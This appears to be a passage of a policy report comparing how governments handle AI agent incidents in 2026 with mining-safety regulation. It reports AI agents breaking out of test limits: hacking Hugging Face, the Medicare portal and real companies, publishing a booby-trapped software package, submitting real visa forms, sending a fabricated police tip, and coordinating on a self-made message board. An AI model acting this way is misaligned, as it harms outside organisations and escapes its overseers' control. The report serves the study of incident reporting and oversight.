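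OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. It also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to step in sooner:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
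- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

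Staff responded to each alert but apparently did not connect them, much as Queensland's inspectors had failed to connect the methane reports from the Grosvenor mine. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen login details and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

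### The Medicare breach

The Medicare agent had an ordinary task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. It then broke into the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

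| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 10–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| OpenAI discovers its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It then waited at least 29 more days before emailing an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

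A legal deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened the 29-day wait, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The government also needed a faster way to get a warning from a public inbox to the people in charge.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised and, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in October and described new safety measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

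Queensland's mining law avoids this problem by requiring the warning first and the investigation report later.

### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August.

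OpenAI gave the reviewers generous access for a voluntary review. It shared about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and invited the reviewers back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. By comparison, the US mine safety agency took 16 months to publish its report on the Sago mine explosion.

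But the reviewers had no legal powers, unlike a mines inspector:

| | METR at OpenAI | Queensland mines inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | The law, for any serious accident or high potential incident |
| Witnesses | Asked to speak to researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth | Can require witnesses to answer, even if the answers might incriminate them |
| Access | Could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved | Can go to the mine, and must do so after a death |
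| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The regulator can publish information about an incident in the public interest |

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also powered some of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

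METR worked by invitation, and it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from letting outsiders in had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

The review's narrow scope probably matters most for other companies. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. They left out how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would need this information before requiring a safeguard across the industry. After Sago, investigators could tell that the rule on seals itself had to change, but METR could not settle the equivalent question for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI maintains that the monitoring in its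 public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. METR thought filters that OpenAI had switched off for the tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside its remit.

### Does an intrusion count as a serious incident in Europe?

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers must do so without undue delay and describe what they are doing to fix the problem.

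The Act defines a serious incident by its results, mainly death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta argue that the Hugging Face attack may not qualify because it had none of these results. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that developers might not have to report future incidents.

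The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires the harm to have happened. If an agent gained control of a company's live systems and then stopped, the incident might not qualify, even if that access could have caused serious damage. Whether to report it would be a much easier question in Queensland, where mines must report near misses too.

The Act may also exclude some of the models most likely to be involved in such attacks. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research prototype that it did not intend to release. METR estimated that this model powered about 95% of the agents and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, powered the rest. If a future attack involved only an unreleased model, the developer could argue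 that the Act did not require it to report the attack.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to Fischer and Presta. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not file a formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems".

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' earlier disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

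These requests carry more weight than METR's because the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers, and to demand access to a model for evaluation. However, a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta described an investigation but mentioned no finding or fine.

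If the AI Office establishes that a serious intrusion counts under the reporting duty even when nobody is hurt, every developer covered by the duty will have to report such intrusions, without a new EU law. If it loses that argument, it will have to rely on voluntary reports or ask legislators to change the definition of a reportable incident.

### What Australia has accepted, and what it has enacted

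Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a "rapid review" led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Under its *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, the review would assess whether the country's laws, reporting rules and information-sharing arrangements were good enough for cyber incidents involving AI. PM&C worked with the government's cybersecurity agencies, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose handling of the warning was part of the problem.

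Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later, and said the government accepted all of them. But some only ask the government to consider a measure. The third, for example, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reporting would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

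On the same day, Albanese went further than the recommendation. He promised a law that would require companies developing the most advanced AI to notify the government of incidents quickly, maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties.

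| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Urgent security review of outdated government computer systems | Ordered in September |
| Mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluation and a regulator | Promised, with legislation expected in 2027 |
| A deadline in hours or days for reporting | Not announced |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Accepted as an option to consider |
| Criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches | Accepted as an option to consider |

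The "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a company's AI model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Hacking laws often depend on a person's intention, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to break in. The proposed offence would avoid this difficulty by focusing on the company's precautions.

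It would still be narrower than Queensland's mining duty, which a company can breach before anyone is harmed. It would also leave companies and courts to work out what "reasonable steps" means for an AI agent. Australia has not yet announced an equivalent of Queensland's recognised standards to guide them.

A criminal offence could also make companies less willing to look for past incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through its own review, and a company that fears prosecution may search less thoroughly. The coal company Idemitsu made a similar complaint about mining penalties after Grosvenor. Mandatory reporting would reduce the incentive to stay quiet about a known incident, but a company cannot report an incident it has not found. The law would probably need to reward prompt disclosure, or at least treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

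### The findings that Australia withheld

The government published the recommendations but not the report behind them. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, which is plausible because a detailed account of weak points in government systems could help an attacker. In October, officials had to take several government websites offline after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

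Other AI developers, though, need to know specifically what restrictions the agent got past, why OpenAI's monitoring missed it for weeks, and what would have stopped it. This matters to them because Google and Meta models also broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. The government could probably publish this information without describing its own networks in detail, as METR and OpenAI did when they published long accounts of the Hugging Face attack with some details removed.

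The withheld report may not answer these questions, because its terms of reference mostly covered the government's own preparations. Much of the public timeline comes from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in November at a senator's request. They show when officials learned of the breach but are little help in preventing another. A developer that wants to learn from the Medicare breach has to depend largely on what OpenAI chooses to disclose, whereas after Grosvenor any mine manager could read the Board of Inquiry's account of how gas drainage had fallen behind production.

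## Anthropic's 2026 disclosures and the United States reporting rules

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. By September it had reported four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In October it disclosed less serious incidents, including 20 visa applications that one model sent to the State Department and an invented murder tip that another sent to police in Philadelphia. The White House responded by telling all AI companies that they had to report incidents, but it cited no law and named no penalty. Some state laws do create a legal duty to report, but they probably define incidents too narrowly to cover any of these.

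### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the first search found. In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

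- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the system as real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
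- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

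In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its September report, it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope and unconcealed. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked. The change matters to other developers because the two explanations call for different safeguards. Checking every network connection before a test would have prevented all four intrusions, but it would not change a model's tendency to attack a system that is probably real.

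### The visa applications and the police tip

The model that applied for visas was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

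In the Philadelphia incident, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and not passed on for investigation.

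Anthropic disclosed these cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw or got around limits on access to data. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), Axios identified one of the organisations on 25 October, reporting that Claude had got around a paywall on a Georgia state website to collect vote totals, and Anthropic confirmed the report.

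| | Event | Anthropic finds it | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three intrusions | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, though one of the three had not been reached by 30 July |
| Fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October |

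For the fourth intrusion and the police tip, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. In the visa case, Anthropic could probably have prevented the 19 applications in August if it had noticed the single one in May.

Anthropic was also slower to give notice in October than in July. In July, it notified the companies it could reach no more than three days after finding the first intrusions, but in October it took at least eight days to notify the State Department. Perhaps the October cases seemed less urgent, since Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. It nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

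### A mandate without a statute

The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to AI, so its documents use "super intelligence" for existing systems. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. In early October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

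Anthropic's disclosure led to the Force's first major demand. In a statement on 9 October, the Force's leaders wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They said the process was "not optional" and called it a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

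The statement does not identify a law that creates this obligation. It also does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or give a penalty for failing to report. It does mention a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, which is probably the accord. That might give the government some leverage over the companies that signed, but it is a weak basis for the duty the statement places on "all SI companies". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out of their limits.

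The government has other ways to apply pressure. Agencies can stop buying a company's products, for example, and one of the Force's co-chairs is the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. A company might well comply to avoid a conflict with the White House. But no one has specified a penalty for an AI company that ignores the Force, whereas a mine manager who disobeys a Queensland inspector's directive can go to prison for up to two years.

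A company that wanted to comply also had no official process to follow. On 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing one. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the start of that work. Counted from the meeting, the 120 days would end in mid-February 2027. Voluntary channels for reporting incidents to federal agencies opened the day after the meeting, but at the end of November companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

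### The ten voluntary practices

Those channels came with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. As gHale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the advice is aimed especially at models that are not yet on sale and those running with reduced safeguards. The EU's AI Act may not cover these models.

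The document defines two kinds of event:

- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and nobody outside the company has to be affected.
- A **near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

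"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies would not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face attack was, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without hacking anything.

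Including implicit limits was sensible. Anthropic had not told Claude Haiku 4.5 to avoid police tip forms, and a narrower definition would have given developers a reason to write vague instructions. The word "significant" is more of a problem, because two companies could classify the same event differently. The agencies list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime.

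The definition of a control incident also differs from Queensland's definition of a high potential incident because it depends on whether an agent crossed a limit, not on how much harm the event caused or could have caused. It covers a harmless escape that may be an early sign of something worse, but it excludes harm from a system that stays within its limits, such as a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager dangerous replies. California and other states deal with chatbots in separate laws.

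Several of the recommended safeguards closely match what went wrong in 2026:

| Recommended safeguard | Incident in which it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board they had made |
| Restrict network access to an approved list where possible, through a monitored gateway | Anthropic's security tests had open internet access by mistake |
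| Give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of a task | Anthropic had not ruled out form submissions before the Philadelphia tip |
| Create a channel for reports from affected outsiders | Hugging Face detected an attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |

After an incident, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. They also want companies to verify that containment works and strengthen it before restarting the agents. OpenAI's experience supports this advice, since its agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed testing in July.

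The last three practices are that a company should coordinate with the people and organisations affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Public sharing matters most for preventing a repeat elsewhere, because a private report to the government does not reach competitors. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, draws a similar distinction. It describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for "collective learning and prevention".

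More than 400 people attended that workshop, two months before the Hugging Face attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated 2 November, announced a report on the workshop's findings. The report lists remaining work, including updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how companies collect evidence, and clarifying who is responsible when an incident involves a developer, a business using its model and an ordinary user.

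None of these federal documents clearly creates a binding duty:

| Document | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Nearest equivalent in mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Late September | A promise by the companies that signed | ICMM members' commitment to the tailings standard |
| White House statement | 9 October | Described as mandatory, but cites no statute and names no penalty | An inspector's directive, without the penalty for disobeying it |
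| Ten practices | 16 October | Advice | A Queensland guidance note |
| NIST's workshop report | Announced 2 November | None, as it records views and plans | None |

If an agent causes damage, the victim's lawyers could still cite the practices in court as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

### Three state laws with one narrow definition

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta describe their main differences:

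| | Start | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |

All three use essentially the same definition of a reportable event. In California's statute, a "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

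- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Broadly, this is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
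- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the deception part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed, and it requires a link to catastrophe. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. A state that wanted to learn from near misses would therefore receive very few reports, no matter how short it made the reporting deadline.

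The visa case shows how much depends on the wording:

| Definition | Does it cover the visa applications? |
|---|---|
| "Incidents involving their models" (White House) | Yes, but the phrase could cover almost any fault |
| Control incident (federal practices) | Probably, if 20 applications to a live government system are "significant" |
| Near miss (federal practices) | Possibly, if the applications were not significant enough to be a control incident |
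| Cybersecurity incident (federal law) | Arguably, because the definition includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies as well as compromised systems |
| Critical safety incident (the three state laws) | Almost certainly not, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic |

Hoefer also thought the case looked a lot like a control incident. The definition that fits it best is therefore in a nonbinding document, while the state laws that require reporting almost certainly don't cover the case.

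If the state laws had covered the applications, whether Anthropic reported on time would have depended on which deadline applied. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about something it had found in late September. That would have missed a 72-hour deadline, but it would have met a 15-day one if Anthropic made the discovery on 23 September or later.

### Victims and lawsuits

Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" and objected that unsolved murders "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's view that the October cases had minimal impact fairly describes what followed, but this was partly luck, because a tip that got past the spam filter could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope.

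*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) makes a broader complaint, arguing that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to accept reports from outsiders, and the White House went further and demanded help for anyone harmed. But an organisation can use a reporting channel only if it knows about an incident. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic first managed to reach in July had detected the intrusions, so both depended on Anthropic to search for the intrusions and notify them.

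Voluntary disclosure does not always work well. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They add that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which raises the same difficulty as in the Medicare case. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would need evidence of what the developer had failed to do.

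A good incident report contains that evidence, which gives companies a reason not to write one. Hoefer warned that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. He cited work in which GovAI, a think tank, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. California has taken a small step by exempting incident reports from public records requests, although a court could presumably still order a company to hand over its own records.

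Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of incidents despite the reasonable fear of lawsuits. Keeping incident reports out of court altogether would probably make other companies more open, but it would also deprive victims of some of the best evidence available to them. In several of these cases, the victims learned of the incident only from the company that caused it.

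## What separated fast rules from slow ones

Brazil banned upstream tailings dams three weeks after the Brumadinho collapse, while MSHA took 31 years from the first death in its count to require sensors on continuous mining machines. The table below ranks the cases by the time from the incident to a government's adoption of a binding duty or, for tyres, a recognised standard. The AI agent intrusions come last because they have not yet led to either. "Full compliance" is the last main deadline, and a dash marks a step with no known date.

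| Case and starting point | Harm | First warning or order | First standard | Binding duty | Full compliance | Main evidence | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream dams, January 2019 | 270 or 272 dead | – | 18 months (global, voluntary) | 3 weeks | Due after 3 years 1 month, but 42 dams remained in July 2026 | Four earlier failures | Dam owners seeking extensions |
| Rock dust, April 2010 | 29 dead | 5½ months | None | 5½ months | 7½ months | Explosion tests | None who changed the rule |
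| Mine seals, January 2006 | 12 dead, then 5 at Darby | 5 months | 6½ months (through mine plans) | 16½ months | 2 years 9 months, for new seals | Tests and modelling | National Mining Association |
| Companion chatbots, February 2024 | Two teenagers' suicides | – | None | 19½ months | 22 months for the main duties | Individual cases | Technology trade groups |
| Driverless cars, October 2023 | One serious injury | 22 days (Cruise only) | None | 2 years 7 months for the main rules | 2 years 9 months | Emergency-call records, crash reports | Operators |
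| Critical controls, May 2020 | Five burned | 7 months | None | 4 years 1 month | 6 years 1 month | Public inquiry | BHP and BMA |
| Tyres, February 2004 | Four dead before the standard | Within 18 months | 12 years 10 months | None | – | Three inquests | Firms disputing blame |
| Machine sensors, 1984 | 35 dead | 20 years | None | 31 years | 34 years | Accident reviews, field tests | Operators doubting reliability |
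| AI agent intrusions, June 2026 | No known injuries | 4 months (US advice) | None | None | – | Company and METR accounts | – |

The sensor figures depend on the starting point. Counted from 2006, when MSHA approved the first two devices, the rule took about nine years, which is still longer than any other binding duty in the table took.

A fast rule also does not guarantee fast protection. Mines could comply with the rock dust rule by spreading more of a material they already used, but Brazilian companies had to dismantle or stabilise enormous structures.

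### Five explanations for speed

The size of the disaster explains much of the difference in speed. In *After Disaster*, Birkland calls sudden calamities "focusing events" because they make the public and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The three fastest rules in the table followed the three deadliest accidents, in order of the number killed. The rules on tyres and mining machines, which usually killed one person at a time, took longest.

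The chatbot law fits this explanation worst, since it followed two separate deaths but took less than 20 months. Wiener (2014), a law professor, suggested that outcry depends on how surprising an event is compared with the usual level of risk, and on whether there is an identifiable victim and someone to blame. The chatbot lawsuits identified both a victim and someone to blame. A high death toll also doesn't guarantee a rule. In 2001, two explosions, the second fuelled by coal dust, killed 13 miners at an Alabama coal mine, but the federal rock dust requirement stayed the same for another nine years.

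Having a known remedy seems to matter much less. Tyres are the clearest counterexample, because an Australian Standard had included the instruction to deflate them since 1997 and following it took only minutes, yet this did not bring a quick rule. A simple remedy may even delay a rule by encouraging officials to think that one more reminder will be enough.

Finished research helps explain why the rock dust rule took 11 months less than the seals rule. Brumadinho fits this explanation worst, since ANM wrote its technical case in under three weeks, but a ban doesn't require working out a number the way a rule on seal strength does. Regulators can also leave research unused. Center for Progressive Reform's *MSHA Issues Emergency Rule to Prevent Coal Dust Explosions* cites reporter Ken Ward's finding that MSHA had evidence from at least 2006 that its rock dust standard was inadequate.

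Investigators with legal powers improve a rule's content more than they speed up its adoption. Grosvenor is the case that least supports a link between legal powers and speed. A formal board of inquiry recommended critical control duties within seven months, but parliament took another three and a half years to enact them. In contrast, MSHA issued its rock dust rule more than a year before it published its report on Upper Big Branch.

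Organised pressure helped in some cases. Megan Garcia testified for California's chatbot law, and investors pushed for the global tailings standard. The tyre case again fits this explanation least well, because the union, the mine and the inspectorate made joint submissions to the Davis inquest almost ten years before the minister approved a standard. Groups can also press for delay, as the American miners' union did when it joined companies in asking for more research on sensors for haulage vehicles.

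Deadlines may explain more than some of these five factors. The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that critics had faulted MSHA's slow rulemaking before Sago, but that the agency sped up once the MINER Act set deadlines. By the end of 2008 it had issued final standards on evacuation, penalties, rescue teams, seals, conveyor belts and refuges, though not always on time. The sensor rule had no such deadline and took more than three years after public comments closed. In Queensland, two tyre inquests set no deadline and led to no recognised standard. A third inquest set a deadline, and a standard followed in 27 months.

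Most likely, a disaster gets officials started, a ban or finished research gives them a requirement they can write into a rule, and a deadline keeps them working after public attention fades.

### How much proof each step needed

A warning needs very little proof. In 2015 Queensland's chief inspector reissued an alert about a burst tyre before anyone knew what had happened at the Dawson mine. A wrong alert does little harm because mines can ignore it, but they can also ignore a correct alert or a coroner's recommendation. Thiess, which employed the worker killed at Dawson, would not say whether it had acted on coroner O'Connell's recommendations from the previous year, according to SBS's *Probe continues into tyre blast death*. Thiess also employed Donald Rabbitt, who died changing a wheel in 2020.

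A standard that allows alternatives needs a credible explanation of the accident and a method that experts broadly agree on. The tyre standard relied on inquests, which use a lower level of proof than a criminal trial. In findings on a death involving a continuous mining machine, the Office of the State Coroner (2009) explained that a coroner decides what is more likely than not and does not have to follow the rules of evidence, but cannot declare anyone guilty or civilly liable. This level of proof seems reasonable for a recognised standard, because a mine that has a better method can still use that method.

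A rule that requires a specific safeguard raises two questions: whether the danger is serious enough, and whether the safeguard will work. MSHA's emergency power lets it act with less proof that the danger is serious, but the agency still documented the danger carefully when it made the rock dust rule permanent. In the Federal Register (2011), it identified six explosions between 1976 and 2001 in which poor rock dusting contributed to 46 deaths. That total matches the accident descriptions only if it excludes miners killed before coal dust joined the explosion, such as two killed by flames from blasting at a Kentucky mine in 1982.

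NIOSH's explosion tests answered the second question. They also showed that the share of incombustible material needed to stop a flame depends much less on how fine the coal is as that share approaches 80% of the dust. MSHA could therefore justify a single figure for mines with finer or coarser coal dust. It had no comparable evidence for NIOSH's 640 psi seals.

Governments that understand a harm better than its remedy can instead ban the activity, as Brazil did, or require companies to produce a plan, as California did with its suicide-prevention protocols and Queensland did with critical controls. Requiring a plan takes less proof that any particular safeguard works, but it gives companies more room to choose a poor one.

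Good evidence for a mandate can help prevent injuries as well as help the mandate survive a court challenge. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that measures based on firm evidence about what causes injuries prevented more of them.

### Which objections changed the rules

Companies and other opponents raised five broad kinds of objection:

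| Dispute over | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A reviewer for the mining lobby called a detonation behind a seal "virtually impossible" | MSHA kept all three strength levels |
| Feasibility | Approved sensors could not tell whether a machine was cutting coal | MSHA dropped the requirement during cutting |
| Cost | A company said MSHA had understated the price of seals | MSHA kept the strength requirements |
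| Timing | Operators wanted to fit sensors during scheduled rebuilds | MSHA doubled the deadline for most existing machines |
| Liability | Grosvenor witnesses refused to answer questions that might incriminate them | The Board postponed its findings on 27 methane incidents |

Objections about feasibility and timing changed proposed rules the most. Operators knew things about their equipment that regulators did not, and regulators could often accept these objections while keeping the main safeguard. The haulage proposal was an exception, because technical objections helped stop it altogether.

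Arguments about cost rarely succeeded on their own, but some were recast as arguments about timing. Fitting a sensor during a rebuild is cheaper than taking a working machine out of service to fit one, so a longer deadline also saved money.

Disputes over cause did little to slow a rule once a public body had done its own tests. One commenter said MSHA's 120 psi design load for seals was already the highest in any coal-producing country, while others wanted 640 psi. Having critics on both sides probably also made it easier for the agency to keep 120 psi.

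Liability had more effect on what investigators could learn than on the wording of rules.

Companies can also influence a rule by supporting it. Fishback, an economic historian, found that large employers had considerable power in state governments when American states wrote their early mine and factory safety rules, and that they probably helped shape those rules. Some coal companies supported the sensor rule after buying sensors. A rule with such support can still be good, but regulators should check whether it requires more than its supporters already do.

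### Whether the rules reduced deaths

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, compared death rates before and after three US federal coal mining laws. They found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced deaths, but did not report the same effect for the 1952 law, even though it followed an explosion that killed more than 100 miners. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections under the 1969 law reduced deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect.

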